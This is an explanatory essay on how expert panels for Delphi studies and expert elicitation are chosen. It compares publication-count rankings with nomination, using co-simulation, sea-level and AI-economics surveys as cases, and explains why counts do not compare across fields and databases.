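# Choosing expert panels by publication counts and by nomination

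## How expert panels are chosen and why publication counts are used

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting estimates, probabilities or judgements from a panel of people with special knowledge. Scientists, companies and public agencies use it when they have to make a decision and the data that would help are missing or uninformative. Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, mention that analysts have used it to fill gaps in risk models for earthquakes, volcanoes, climate change and threats to the food supply. They treat the experts as a source of data. On that view, choosing a panel resembles choosing a data set, and a poor choice does similar damage. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, add that expert judgement should not replace measurements that someone could still take.

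In April 2020, for example, the pandemic was keeping European football out of its stadiums, and almost no research existed on what would happen to the sport. Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues put 15 statements about its future to 110 experts from clubs, leagues, universities and related businesses, as they describe in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (2021). One statement was that investors would hold larger stakes in European clubs by 2022. The panelists judged how likely each event was, or when it would happen, and rated how much it would matter and how welcome it would be. They could also write arguments on either side.

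This was a Delphi study, in which panelists, usually anonymous to one another, answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. The football researchers used a newer variant without fixed rounds, in which software keeps the group's results up to date and panelists return when they like. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the method around 1950. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) list its four features in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* as anonymity, repetition, feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers.

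In an ordinary survey, respondents answer once, without knowing what anyone else thinks. This suits a study that needs a large, representative sample, or one about how people feel about a policy already in force. A Delphi study suits the question of whether a government could introduce such a policy within three years. Separate interviews let the researcher follow up interesting remarks, but the experts don't have to face each other's arguments, and the researcher alone combines their views afterwards. Interviews can also help prepare a Delphi study. The football research team held 15 one-hour interviews to find out what its statements should be about.

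### From a question to a panel

Organisers begin by deciding what knowledge the question needs. Häder (2000), in *Die Expertenauswahl bei Delphi-Befragungen*, a German guide to choosing Delphi panelists, suggests identifying all the expertise a problem requires before looking for people who hold it. In Häder's hypothetical example, a study has to estimate the date of the first crewed landing on Mars. Besides engineers, the organisers need people from medicine and psychology, because the crew will spend a long time weightless, and people from politics and business, because somebody has to approve and fund the mission. A field left out at this stage tends to stay out, because ranking the candidates later does not add new ones.

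Next the organisers list everyone their selection method could pick, which statisticians call the sampling frame. They rank or filter the names, send invitations, and see who accepts. Some build the list with a template called the Knowledge Resource Nomination Worksheet. In *An Empirical Survey on Co-simulation* (2019), a Delphi study about running several simulation programs together, the organisers used it to sort experts into academia and industry before searching for names, so that they wouldn't miss an important group. In *Modeling and simulation of large-scale Systems* (2019), another engineering study, the organisers filled in the same worksheet using a literature search, their own and consultants' experience, and suggestions from the first experts, then ranked the names by publications and citations. They contacted 32 people, and 25 completed the questionnaire.

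That 78 per cent response rate is high. Beiderbeck and colleagues got 71 per cent for their preparatory interviews, where they could draw on their own contacts, but 16.2 per cent for the main study. They advise planning on 10 per cent, which means inviting 800 people for a panel of 80. Some fields may not have that many experts. Panelists also drop out between rounds, and Khodyakov and colleagues note that losing half or more is not rare.

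Steinert and Ruggeri (2020), in *Who are Our Experts?*, modelled who takes part in expert surveys, using 414 observations. Scholars whose research was close to the subject were the most likely to respond. Highly cited scholars, women and specialists in particular world regions were less likely to respond. An organiser who works down a list ranked by citations may therefore get the most refusals from the people at the top.

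### Four ways to find the people

Organisers can choose panel members by publication counts from a database, by nomination, by fixed criteria such as job and years of experience, or by testing how accurate people are.

The publication count is the number of a person's publications that match a search in a citation database, for instance all papers since 2015 with "groundwater" in the title. The citation count is the number of times that other works in the database cite the person's publications. The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, combines the two. It is the largest number *h* for which the person has *h* publications with at least *h* citations each. A researcher with ten papers, cited 50, 30, 12, 8, 5, 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 times, has a publication count of 10 and a citation count of 112. The h-index is 5, because five of the papers have at least five citations each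 but only four have six or more. If the most cited paper had 5,000 citations instead of 50, the h-index would still be 5.

Several databases supply publication counts. Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, and Web of Science, owned by the company Clarivate, are subscription services that cover selected journals and conference proceedings. Google Scholar is a free search engine that collects scholarly documents from across the web, including theses and unpublished manuscripts. OpenAlex is a free catalogue of research run by the nonprofit OurResearch, and anyone may download its data. Because coverage differs, the same person has a different count in each, and a count means little without the name of the database, the search terms and the date. Researchers also publish more in some fields than in others, and some analysts try to correct for this by dividing a person's count by the average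 for the field, which is called field normalisation.

Nomination means adding candidates whom other people name. If those candidates are asked to name others in turn, the method is called snowball sampling. Nomination can reach practitioners, who know the subject mainly from working in it and may publish little. Nominations can come from organisations as well as friends. *Delphi Technique on Nursing Competence Studies*, a review, includes studies in which organisations put forward their own staff based on criteria the researchers had set beforehand.

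Panels chosen by fixed criteria are open to anyone who meets a stated condition. *Developing a socio-ecological framework for promoting physical activity*, a Chinese study about children and adolescents, required panelists to hold at least an associate professorship or an equivalent title and to have worked in the area for five years. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) drew eleven names from the editorial board of a privacy journal and the committee of a specialist conference.

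Organisers can also choose experts by testing their accuracy. They ask candidates seed questions, which are questions from the panel's subject whose true answers the organisers know or will learn, and then choose or weight people by their scores. Resources, the magazine of an American environmental research institute, published an argument for this approach, which favours a forecaster's record over citations or status. Being three years off about an airliner's age is a less serious error than being three years off about one's own daughter's age, so the organisers need a common scale for scoring. They usually have to create the record as well, because, as Bolger and Wright point out, little or no objective data on experts' past performance exist outside short-term tasks such as weather forecasting. The organisers also have to find candidates in some other way before they can test them.

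In practice, researchers mix these methods, often without explaining how. In 2020, Stefanie Mauksch, Heiko von der Gracht and Theodore Gordon reviewed the ways of identifying experts for studies of the future. SIBE, von der Gracht's business school, announced the review in *How experts become experts* (2020) and wrote, as background, that the criteria for selecting experts are often unclear.

Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, examined 287 Delphi studies. In 78 per cent the organisers sought out people with particular characteristics, in 29 per cent they used snowball sampling, and in 12 per cent they issued open calls. About a third of the studies combined strategies. These categories do not separate out publication counts, which can be one of the "particular characteristics". Niederberger and Spranger (2020), in *Delphi Technique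 in Health Sciences*, drew together twelve earlier reviews covering 883 Delphi studies, and found that the criteria researchers most often stated were affiliation, recommendation by others and years of experience. In one of those reviews, on palliative care, 22 per cent of studies considered academic factors such as title or number of publications. Publication counts seem to be used in a minority of studies in that field, and seldom as the only criterion.

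Some studies combine several ways of choosing experts. For *Core principles of evolutionary medicine*, the organisers asked six recognised experts for names. The five who replied suggested 24 different people, and the organisers added 32 more whom they knew from publications and conference activity. In *Update on Interventional Management of Neuropathic Pain*, the Spanish pain specialists considered h-index, papers and citations as well as years of clinical practice and local standing, because they wanted knowledge from different perspectives.

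### Representative panels and accurate panels

Organisers often want both representativeness and validity from a panel, and write as if one guaranteed the other. Representativeness is how well the panel covers the kinds of people and knowledge the organisers claim it represents. Validity is how far the panel's answers are true, or measure what the organisers say they measure.

A panel can be representative without being accurate, or accurate without being representative. Most geologists in 1940 rejected the idea that continents move, so a panel that perfectly represented the profession would have been wrong. Five forecasters with excellent records, all from one agency, may give the best available probability of a flood, but their estimate wouldn't show what hydrologists in general believe.

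Which property matters depends on the study's aim. According to Häder, a study that tries to predict an uncertain fact should be tested against what later happens, while one that tries to establish the views of a defined group of experts should be tested on whether it recorded those views faithfully. Beiderbeck and colleagues hold that the purpose of Delphi studies in general is to bring in the highest level of expertise, not to represent a population.

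Not everyone keeps to this. The Chinese study of physical activity had 17 panelists, from several regions of the country and one from abroad, and it says this spread made the panel more representative. The spread widens the panel's range of knowledge, but 17 people picked by the organisers cannot show how opinion divides among Chinese specialists. By contrast, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of forecasts about computer systems that might have experiences of their own, acknowledges that its panel probably over-represents people who find such systems plausible or important. This is a problem for any claim about what experts in general think. It is harder to tell whether it makes the forecasts worse, since that depends on whether the enthusiasts are right.

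Random sampling is the usual way to get a representative group, but researchers rarely use it for small panels because it requires a list of the whole population, and for most subjects nobody has one. Häder quotes the organisers of a 1995 British technology forecast, who did not know how many experts the country had on each topic and aimed instead for a "critical mass of expertise".

Small panel size is the other obstacle to random selection. Hanea and colleagues report that 5 to 12 experts suffice for a fairly stable average, and that each person beyond 12 adds very little. If one specialist in ten is a practitioner, a random panel of 12 would contain no practitioners about 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²), so an organiser who needs a practitioner does better to invite one. The health studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review had larger panels, with a median of 31 people in the first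 round, yet only 2 per cent of the studies drew people at random from within subgroups. Even a perfect random draw would determine only who is invited, because people can decline.

### The case for counts

People who choose panels by publication counts make a fairly modest case for doing so. One reason they give is that counts take little effort. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, which was developing reporting standards for Delphi studies, took a collection of 7,044 published papers and kept everyone who had written at least five of them. This produced 863 names without asking any colleagues for nominations. Putting seed questions to that many people would have been a separate project.

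A publication count is also repeatable, at least where the database keeps a stable record. Another team that runs the same search on the same data will get the same names, and a critic who suspects bias can run the search to check. Many studies don't give readers enough information to do this. Niederberger and Spranger cite a review of 15 clinical Delphi studies, 14 of which left the selection criteria unclear.

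The argument for publication counts that seems to weigh most with users is that a rule limits organisers' freedom to pick their friends. Organisers may do this for practical as well as dishonest reasons. Beiderbeck and colleagues found that approaching people in their own network sped up the work considerably, but they also warn of bias and homogeneous thinking. *Development of a process to disclose amyloid imaging results* describes a panel on how to tell healthy older volunteers what a brain scan had shown about amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. It defines an expert as someone with at least three years of publications in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, on either amyloid imaging or informed consent for genetic testing. The stated purpose was to base the choice on "objective criteria". *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* likewise classes literature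 searches as objective and colleagues' recommendations as subjective.

"Objective" here means that someone else can apply the rule and get the same list. The list may not contain the best judges, as Hanea and colleagues report that credentials do not correlate with the quality of judgements about uncertain facts. The organisers still have some discretion, because they choose the search terms, the years and the threshold. The amyloid team also considered whether a candidate was lead or senior author and what type of journal published the work. In the co-simulation study, the keyword search filled the academic half of the list, but for industry the organisers added people they knew of from their own experience.

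## Documented panels ranked by publications

*An Empirical Survey on Co-simulation* describes its panel selection, from the first search to the last invitation, in enough detail to follow most of it, and acknowledges that its ranking may have distorted the panel. Such accounts are evidence of what organisers did, but they can't show whether ranking by publications found the best-informed people.

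Engineers use co-simulation when no single program can model everything they are building. An electric car, for example, needs models of its battery, motor and control software, and specialists have spent years refining separate programs for each. Co-simulation couples these programs, so that each computes its own part and passes results to the others as simulated time moves forward. People use it in energy, car making, shipping and railways. Of the publications in Scopus with the keyword "co-simulation", 40 per cent belonged to engineering, 25 per cent to computer science and 11 per cent to mathematics. Gerald Schweiger and six co-authors ran a two-round Delphi study to learn what difficulties people met, which research topics needed more attention and which technical standards looked promising.

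### Five steps from a worksheet

Schweiger's team took its procedure from the Knowledge Resource Nomination Worksheet. André Delbecq and two colleagues devised the worksheet for the nominal group technique, a structured meeting in which people write down ideas alone before discussing them. *The Delphi Method as a Research Tool* (Okoli and Pawlowski, 2004) adapted the worksheet into a five-step procedure for Delphi studies, illustrated with a proposed study of electronic commerce in sub-Saharan Africa.

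Organisers first list kinds of experts, without names. Okoli and Pawlowski list academics, practitioners, government officials and staff of non-governmental organisations, along with the organisations and journals through which to find them. Schweiger's team used only two classes, academia and industry.

Next they fill the classes with names. Okoli and Pawlowski start with the team's personal contacts but warn that these reflect the team's own networks, so they also use a separate source for each class: journals for academics, national chapters of the Internet Society for practitioners, and an international telecommunications directory for officials. Schweiger's team used its keyword search and, for industry, its own experience as well, so people in industry got onto the first list only if they had published something or the organisers knew them.

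The third step adds people whom others suggest. In the African example, the organisers write to everyone on the list, ask for more names, note who suggested whom and collect biographical details, but do not invite anybody yet. They expect to end up with about 200 names. In *Methods Moment*, a short guide for librarians, Sablatzky (2022) has the researcher invite people while asking them for suggestions. This saves a round of letters but leaves less to decide in the later sorting, because the people on the list have already agreed to serve. Schweiger's team wrote to its initial experts and expanded both classes with the names they suggested. It does not report how many names this added.

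Schweiger's team departed furthest from Okoli and Pawlowski's procedure at the ranking step. Okoli and Pawlowski split the candidates into one list per class, so officials compete only with other officials. Two academics and a practitioner each rank every list independently, allowing ties, and then settle their differences together. They consider publications and presentations, as well as years of practice and years in a government post. Schweiger's team ranked its candidates by their number of co-simulation publications in Scopus. Any engineer who got onto the list through colleagues' recommendations was therefore ranked on publications, which an industrial employer may not reward.

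The last step is to invite people. Okoli and Pawlowski work down each list until they have between 10 and 18 panelists per class, and they keep half the places for people who work in the region. Schweiger's team contacted 15 experts for the first round and got 12 completed questionnaires after a reminder. For the second round it contacted 70 people, and 53 replied: 24 from academia, 19 from industry and 10 who did not say where they worked.

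In the first round, 7 people declared themselves academics, only 2 declared themselves industry experts, and 3 did not declare. The organisers drew up the second questionnaire mainly from these 12 people's answers and from recent literature. At least 41 of the 53 people in the second round had not answered in the first, so they could react to the earlier group's answers but had none of their own to revise.

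### What the organisers conceded

Schweiger's team writes that some measures of scientific impact work well for comparing researchers within one field but not across fields with different publishing habits. Co-simulation draws on several fields, so the team accepts that readers can see choosing experts by this ranking as a threat to validity.

The team handled the industry experts separately. It ranked them by Scopus count too, then added people it knew had worked with co-simulation for a long time and understood both theory and practice. The team acknowledges that this selection may limit how representative the results are, but says that the answers showed the respondents to be experienced and that the additions brought in people who do not concentrate on publishing.

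The study can't show whether the additions improved the results, because none of its questions had a known answer. The organisers asked panelists for opinions and personal experience: which standard they considered widely accepted, how often they had run into particular problems, which research topics had received too little attention, and which of two strengths or weaknesses mattered more. With seed questions, whose answers are known in advance, the team could have scored the added experts against those chosen by their Scopus counts. Without them, even a clear difference between the two groups would not show which was nearer the truth. The team also doesn't report how many of the 19 industry panelists it added from among its own acquaintances.

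The choice of panelists may well have affected the study's main finding. The panel named the Functional Mock-up Interface, a standard format for exchanging models between simulation programs, as the most promising standard for every type of co-simulation. Panelists also named the Modelica Conference as by far the most important outlet for their work, and the interface is one of its two key topics. Schweiger's team itself connects the two results. If the keyword search and the suggestions both led to people in this conference's community, a panel recruited elsewhere might have preferred a different standard.

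The organisers are inconsistent about how far their results generalise. They say nobody can conclude from the answers on standards which ones industry and academia widely use, because the sample is too small and possible selection biases are too strong. Yet when describing their recruitment, they say they can "safely state" that a significant share of co-simulation experts took part. They don't estimate how many such experts there are, and the two works they cite there are ones they had used earlier for advice on panel size. A panel of 53 is ample by that advice, but its share of all co-simulation experts can't be calculated without an estimate of the total.

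### The sister study

Schweiger, two of the same colleagues, and two new co-authors used the worksheet again for *Modeling and simulation of large-scale Systems*. The study compared causal modelling, in which the engineer fixes in advance which quantities are inputs and which are outputs, with acausal modelling, in which the engineer writes down the equations and the software works out what to solve for. Of the 25 panelists, 14 were from universities, 8 were from industry, and 3 did not say.

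When describing the five steps, the organisers say they ranked the experts by publications and citations, but when discussing validity, they say they chose the academics "exclusively" by number of publications. The two rules can give different panels. A candidate with twelve papers and 60 citations in total would rank above one with five papers and 900 citations if only publications counted, but could rank below if citations counted too, depending on the weights. The organisers acknowledge that no generally accepted measure compares researchers across disciplines, and defend their rule as the most transparent one. However, a reader who wanted to repeat it would have to guess which version they had used.

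To check its panel, this team also asked the experts to rate their own knowledge of each approach on a four-point scale, and more than 80 per cent claimed high or moderate expertise in both. The organisers conclude from this that they avoided biased answers, which goes too far. Self-ratings can show that panelists know both approaches, but the panel could still have more supporters of one than of the other. On average, the panelists rated their expertise higher in acausal modelling (3.5 against 3.2), which they also judged more suitable for large systems. The gap in ratings is small and may mean nothing.

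### A publication threshold for sea-level experts

Climate researchers have recruited much larger panels from a database alone. Horton, Rahmstorf and colleagues (2014), in *Expert assessment of sea-level rise by AD 2100 and AD 2300*, asked how far the oceans would rise under a low and a high warming scenario. On 19 September 2012 they searched Web of Science for journal papers on "sea level" published since 2007, and took the 500 people who had written or co-written the most, at least six each. They found email addresses for 360 of them, of whom 131 (36 per cent) took part. They discarded 41 responses that were blank, full of question marks or illogical, for instance giving a rise above 1 metre a higher probability than a rise above 80 centimetres, which left 90.

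Stefan Rahmstorf, one of the organisers, explained the rule in RealClimate's *Sea-level rise* (2013), a post on a climate science blog. The team wanted to reach people actively doing sea-level research, so it had no interest in formal criteria such as professorships. A count of recent publications suits that aim better than a job title does, because it includes a postdoctoral researcher with seven recent papers and excludes a professor who moved to another subject ten years ago.

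Horton, Khan and colleagues (2020) repeated the survey in *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300*, but selected everyone with six or more papers since 2014. Six was the lowest count on the earlier list. Their search on 15 February 2019 found 878 people. They found addresses for 817, of whom 106 (13 per cent) gave usable answers. Schweiger's response rates were around 80 per cent, perhaps because that team knew some of its panelists and had already written to others for suggestions.

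Many more people reached the threshold of six papers in 2019 than in 2012, although they had only a little over five years to do so, compared with more than five and a half. The organisers attributed the increase mostly to growth in publishing, since the yearly number of papers with "sea level" in the title or keywords rose from 869 in 2009 to 2,012 in 2018. The average number of authors per paper also rose by about one over the same period, and every co-author gets full credit for a paper. Ties may explain some of the increase too. The 2012 search stopped at 500 names, so if more than 500 people had reached six papers, some were left out arbitrarily. The 2020 paper describes the earlier count as covering 2009 to 2013, which cannot be right for a search made in September 2012, so the original paper is the better source for the dates.

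Many of the people the search found did not think they could answer the questions. In both surveys, the main reason people gave for declining was that they lacked expertise in projecting sea-level rise. This was predictable, because a search for "sea level" can also find papers on ancient shorelines, coastal wetlands or flood damage. In the 2020 survey, the respondents divided fairly evenly between modelling (32 per cent), collecting or processing data (35 per cent) and the impacts of sea-level rise (30 per cent). Only 13 per cent gave ice sheets as their expertise, yet 81 per cent of the answers about the greatest source of uncertainty up to 2100 concerned ice sheets.

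A separate study surveyed a small number of ice-sheet specialists and weighted their answers by their scores on test questions. Its likely range for 2100 under a high-emission scenario was 0.8 to 1.7 metres, higher than the 0.63 to 1.32 metres in the 2020 survey. Horton and colleagues suggest that the specialists may hold different views from the wider field. That is plausible, but the two studies also asked their questions and combined the answers differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of selection alone.

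In 2014 the organisers found no significant correlation between experts' estimates and their self-reported h-index. They say this is perhaps to be expected, since they invited only people with strong publication records. The test therefore doesn't show how people with two or three papers would have answered. In 2020 the organisers found no relationship between the projections and career stage, discipline or location. The 2014 panel was 46 per cent North American and 46 per cent European, with too few people from other regions (8 per cent) to allow a comparison.

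### Economists from three pools

In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts from economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. To avoid depending on a single list of economists who work on AI, they drew candidates from events, the literature and institutions.

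The event pool contained speakers and some participants from conferences and public events on the economics of AI. Each event had to take place in the United States or online between the start of 2022 and May 2025 and have a name containing a word from each of two lists, such as "automation" and "productivity". This pool had 481 names. For the institution pool, the organisers took the 100 highest-ranked economics departments and institutions, listed up to 100 people at each, and used an AI system with web search to select those who met their criteria. That left 636 names, some of which were also in the other pools.

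They ranked the literature pool by citations. They searched RePEc, a free index of economics research, for papers filed under the subject code for the choices, consequences and spread of new technology, with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title, keywords or abstract. They divided each paper's citations by its age and added up the results for each author. For example, an economist with two ten-year-old papers cited 200 times each has 400 raw citations, while an economist with a single one-year-old paper cited 50 times has 50. After the adjustment, the first has 20 + 20 = 40 and the second has 50, so the second ranks higher. In a subject where much of the relevant research is recent, a raw count would give most of the places to people who wrote about earlier technology.

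The organisers invited the top ten authors by publication rank. From there down to rank 300 they skipped every third person, because another project using the same pool had invited those people. Economists from any pool needed either 300 citations in total or a post at one of the top 100 institutions, so a new lecturer at one of these institutions could meet this standard with no citations. Every candidate in this group also needed a doctorate in economics or a related field, a job with an employer based in an OECD country, and at least one publication on the economics of AI.

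The event pool could include people the literature search missed, such as an economist who speaks often about AI and work but files papers under labour economics. It could not include a practitioner without a doctorate, because the general criteria still applied. Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts that can eventually be checked, including economic growth by 2030. Someone could then score the forecasts by pool to see whether the economists from conferences did better or worse than those from the citation ranking.

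### Building a ranking, choice by choice

Organisers who rank people with a citation database follow much the same steps in any subject. They pick a database, write a search, set the years and download the matching papers. They then group the papers by author, decide how much credit each author gets, rank the authors, set a cutoff and look for email addresses. A different reasonable choice at any of these steps can change who is selected.

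In this invented example, four candidates compete for two places on a panel about groundwater. The table shows how many papers each has under three versions of the same search.

| Candidate | "Groundwater" in title, since 2015 | In title or keywords, since 2015 | In title or keywords, since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist near retirement | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Ecologist who studies wetlands | 2 | 14 | 7 |
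| Young computer modeller | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Engineer at a water company | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The title search gives the two places to the hydrologist and the modeller, while a search that includes keywords gives them to the ecologist and the hydrologist. If the keyword search also starts in a later year, the ecologist and the modeller get them. With a threshold of six papers instead of two places, the title search admits one person and the keyword search since 2015 admits three. None of these methods selects the engineer, although a panel on why wells fail might need the engineer most.

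Results from real searches vary by similar amounts. In 2018 Web of Science listed 2,012 papers with "sea level" in the title or keywords, but only 527 with it in the title, about a quarter as many. The sea-level organisers also searched KeyWords Plus, terms that an algorithm takes from a paper's references, so a paper can count as sea-level research because of the work it cites. A title search misses relevant papers without the phrase in their titles, while a broad search includes people who work on related topics, as did many of those who declined the survey.

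Some of the differences come from the database. The sea-level searches covered only papers in peer-reviewed journals, so a scientist at a national agency who writes mainly official reports would have scored low. RePEc includes working papers, which economists often circulate years before a journal publishes them. Many co-simulation panelists named a conference as their main outlet, so their counts depend on how well Scopus covers conference proceedings.

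A publication count with no starting date favours people with long careers. Schweiger's team mentions no starting date for its Scopus ranking, so someone who stopped working on co-simulation in 2005 could have outranked someone who began in 2015. The sea-level organisers counted only the last five to six years, which favours recently active researchers. Karger and colleagues included older papers but gave them less weight.

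A cut-off can be a number of people or a number of papers. With a fixed number of people, such as the 500 in 2012, the organiser knows how many invitations to expect, but the standard shifts as the field grows. With a fixed number of papers, the standard stays nominally the same while the list grows. With either cut-off, the organiser may be unable to reach some of the people listed. The sea-level team lost 140 of its 500 experts in 2012, and 61 of 878 in 2019, because it could not find their email addresses. People who have left research or moved to a company are probably harder to find, so this step may remove some of the few practitioners who met the cut-off.

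The organiser also has to decide which papers belong to which person. If a database merges the records of two researchers called J. Li who have written four papers each, the combined record shows eight and passes a threshold of six that neither of them meets. If a woman has published five papers under her maiden name and three under her married name, neither record passes, although she has eight papers in total. Databases give authors identification numbers to prevent this, but the numbers contain errors. An organiser can check the records by hand, which is practical for the 70 people on a co-simulation list but slow for 878 sea-level researchers. The method sections of the co-simulation and sea-level papers don't explain how the organisers handled shared or changed names, so a reader can't tell how many people they wrongly included or left out. Such mistakes would most affect researchers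 with common surnames.

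## Why publication counts do not compare across fields

The hydrologist, the ecologist and the modeller in the groundwater example competed for places on publication counts, but a paper does not stand for the same amount of knowledge in each of their fields. The co-simulation organisers conceded this problem in their own ranking. People in different fields write different numbers of papers, have more or fewer co-authors, and publish in places that databases cover unevenly. Organisers who rank by citations also have to allow for fields that cite more, or sooner, than others.

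### Papers and co-authors

Yair, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *The three cultures in American science*, compared 15 years of work by 6,064 physicists, 5,508 historians and 4,960 economists at 279 American universities. The physicists published a great many papers and very few books, the historians favoured books and wrote few papers, and the economists came in between. The pattern held across individuals and universities. An organiser who ranked candidates for a panel on nuclear arms control by their number of papers would place the physicists far above the historians, whatever either knew about arms control.

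Co-authorship accounts for much of this kind of gap. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, calculates the average number of papers on a researcher's CV as P × k / N, where P is the number of different papers, k the average number of authors per paper and N the number of researchers. Suppose a group of 100 medical researchers and a group of 100 philosophers both produce 100 papers in a year. If the medical papers average 5.7 authors and the philosophy papers 1.5, the medical researchers list an average of 5.7 papers each and the philosophers 1.5, although both groups produced one paper per person.

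The author numbers in this example are real averages, which Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth calculated in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) from 17 million journal articles published between 2000 and 2024. Physics papers averaged 4.3 authors, computer science papers 3.5, economics papers 3.0 and mathematics papers 2.5. In *The Skewness of Scientific Productivity* (2014), Ruiz-Castillo and Costas found that an article in physics and astronomy can have more than 3,000 authors, while the longest author list in mathematics had 36 names.

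Author lists are also getting longer at different speeds. Leibel compared the number of papers researchers wrote in their first ten years, for those who first published in 1996–1999 and those who started in 2011–2014. The later group had 22 per cent more papers in the life sciences and 46 per cent more in chemistry and materials science, with engineering, health and earth sciences in between. The number of authors per paper rose by 39 to 62 per cent. When Leibel divided credit among co-authors, output fell by 9 per cent in the life sciences and rose by 8 per cent in chemistry, but the chemistry increase disappeared under other reasonable methods of calculation. A fixed threshold, such as the six papers that the sea-level surveys required, therefore becomes easier to pass over time without anyone doing more work, and this happens faster for chemists than for biologists.

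Leibel, a specialist with records for more than 200,000 researchers, left out physics, mathematics, the social sciences and the humanities because their publishing and authorship habits make the records hard to compare with those of other fields. Even among the five fields in the study, Leibel compares only changes within each field, not levels. Panel organisers who put engineers and mathematicians in one list are making a comparison that Leibel avoided.

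### References and the speed of citation

Every citation a paper receives is an entry in another paper's reference list, so a field with longer lists produces more citations per paper. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, biology papers had 52 references on average and mathematics papers 29. The length of reference lists can also change quickly within a field. At CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, the average paper had 28.8 references in 2015 and 88.6 in 2024, according to *Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (2024). Authors whose work is read in that community now have about three times as many chances of being cited in each paper.

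The length of reference lists can't be the whole explanation. Biology's are less than twice as long as mathematics', but Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found that articles from 1999 averaged 38.7 citations in developmental biology and 6.0 in mathematics. The two sets of figures cover different years and slightly different fields, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Some of the gap probably comes from how fast a field grows, the age of the work it cites, and how many of the citing papers are in the database.

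Fields also differ in how quickly papers are cited. Researchers usually count citations within a citation window, a fixed period after publication. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (Waltman, 2015) describes an Italian study in which a window of two or three years gave reliable results in every scientific field except mathematics, and another that recommended at least five years for space research. A mathematician who published an important paper three years ago may have few citations for it, while a biochemist with an equally important paper may have dozens.

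Dividing each paper's citations by its age, as the survey of economists on AI did, helps when everyone works in the same subject, but it does not correct for a field that cites slowly. The adjustment needed for age also differs between fields. When Radicchi and colleagues counted citations, haematology articles from 2004 had about half as many as haematology articles from 1999, while nuclear physics articles from 2004 had 64 per cent as many as those from 1999.

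### What databases leave out

Waltman reports from earlier reviews that social scientists and humanities scholars publish more in books, in their own language and for readers outside universities than natural scientists do. Computer scientists and engineers rely heavily on conference papers. An organiser who counts only journal articles misses the books and conference papers. Including conference papers can count the same work twice, because a team often presents a result at a conference and then publishes it in a journal.

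No database covers everything. Scopus includes nearly all of Web of Science (97 per cent of its 2005 publications), but Waltman's review found that both have too few journals in the social sciences and humanities, and too many in English. Web of Science has an estimated 20 to 25 per cent too many English-language journals in those fields. A database of Québec journals contained about 30 per cent more publications in those fields from the province's French-speaking universities than Web of Science did. A sociologist in Montréal who writes in French may therefore rank below a colleague who writes the same number of papers in English.

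OpenAlex covers more open access journals than Web of Science or Scopus. *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals* (2024) looked for 62,701 journals from a worldwide directory and found 10 per cent of them in Web of Science, 12 per cent in Scopus and 55 per cent in OpenAlex. Web of Science and Scopus favoured journals from Europe, North America and Oceania. OpenAlex was more balanced, but it underrepresented African journals as much as Web of Science did.

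Google Scholar covers more books and technical reports than the subscription databases. A 2014 estimate put its coverage at about 87 per cent of the English-language scholarly documents on the web. But Google publishes no list of what it covers, and researchers have found errors in its citation counts and ways to manipulate them. Early studies found it better than the subscription databases for business research and computer science, and worse for chemistry and high-energy physics. It has improved since, so it may no longer be worse in those fields.

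| Database | What it covers well | Main weakness for ranking candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Journals in natural science, engineering and medicine | Few books; few journals that are national or not in English |
| Scopus | The same journals and many more, and more conference papers | Still short of social science and humanities journals |
| Google Scholar | Books, theses, reports and many languages | No list of sources, and many errors |
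| OpenAlex | Over half of free-to-read titles | Still short of African titles |

OpenAlex and Scopus agree fairly well on how many articles institutions publish in leading journals. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) counted articles in top-tier journals and found that 74 per cent of institutions in computer science and 79 per cent in materials science had an OpenAlex count within 10 per cent of their Scopus count. However, missing and surplus papers partly cancel out across an institution's many authors. Waltman cites a study of library and information research in which Web of Science and Scopus gave similar results for whole countries but considerably different ones for single journals and institutions. Panel organisers rank individuals, whose publication lists are shorter still, so such errors are less likely to cancel out.

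Filtering by language does not help much, because the databases label language differently. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compared records that were in both Web of Science and OpenAlex. Chinese was the fifth most common language according to Web of Science, but OpenAlex labelled only 394 of the same articles as Chinese.

### Career length and recent growth

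At most American universities, academics spend their first years on probation before they get tenure, a permanent post. According to *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), their output rises steeply during those years in all 15 disciplines studied and peaks around the year of tenure. After that it falls in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, and stays high in the other ten. The career totals of an economist and a chemist therefore differ more late in their careers than they did at 35. Counting only recent papers does not fix this, because it makes the economist's decline more visible, and an economist who publishes less at 60 does not necessarily know less.

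*Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes* (2024) notes that younger generations start publishing earlier and publish more per year, and that this growth also varies by discipline. It adds that part of the rise in some disciplines may come from databases adding journals.

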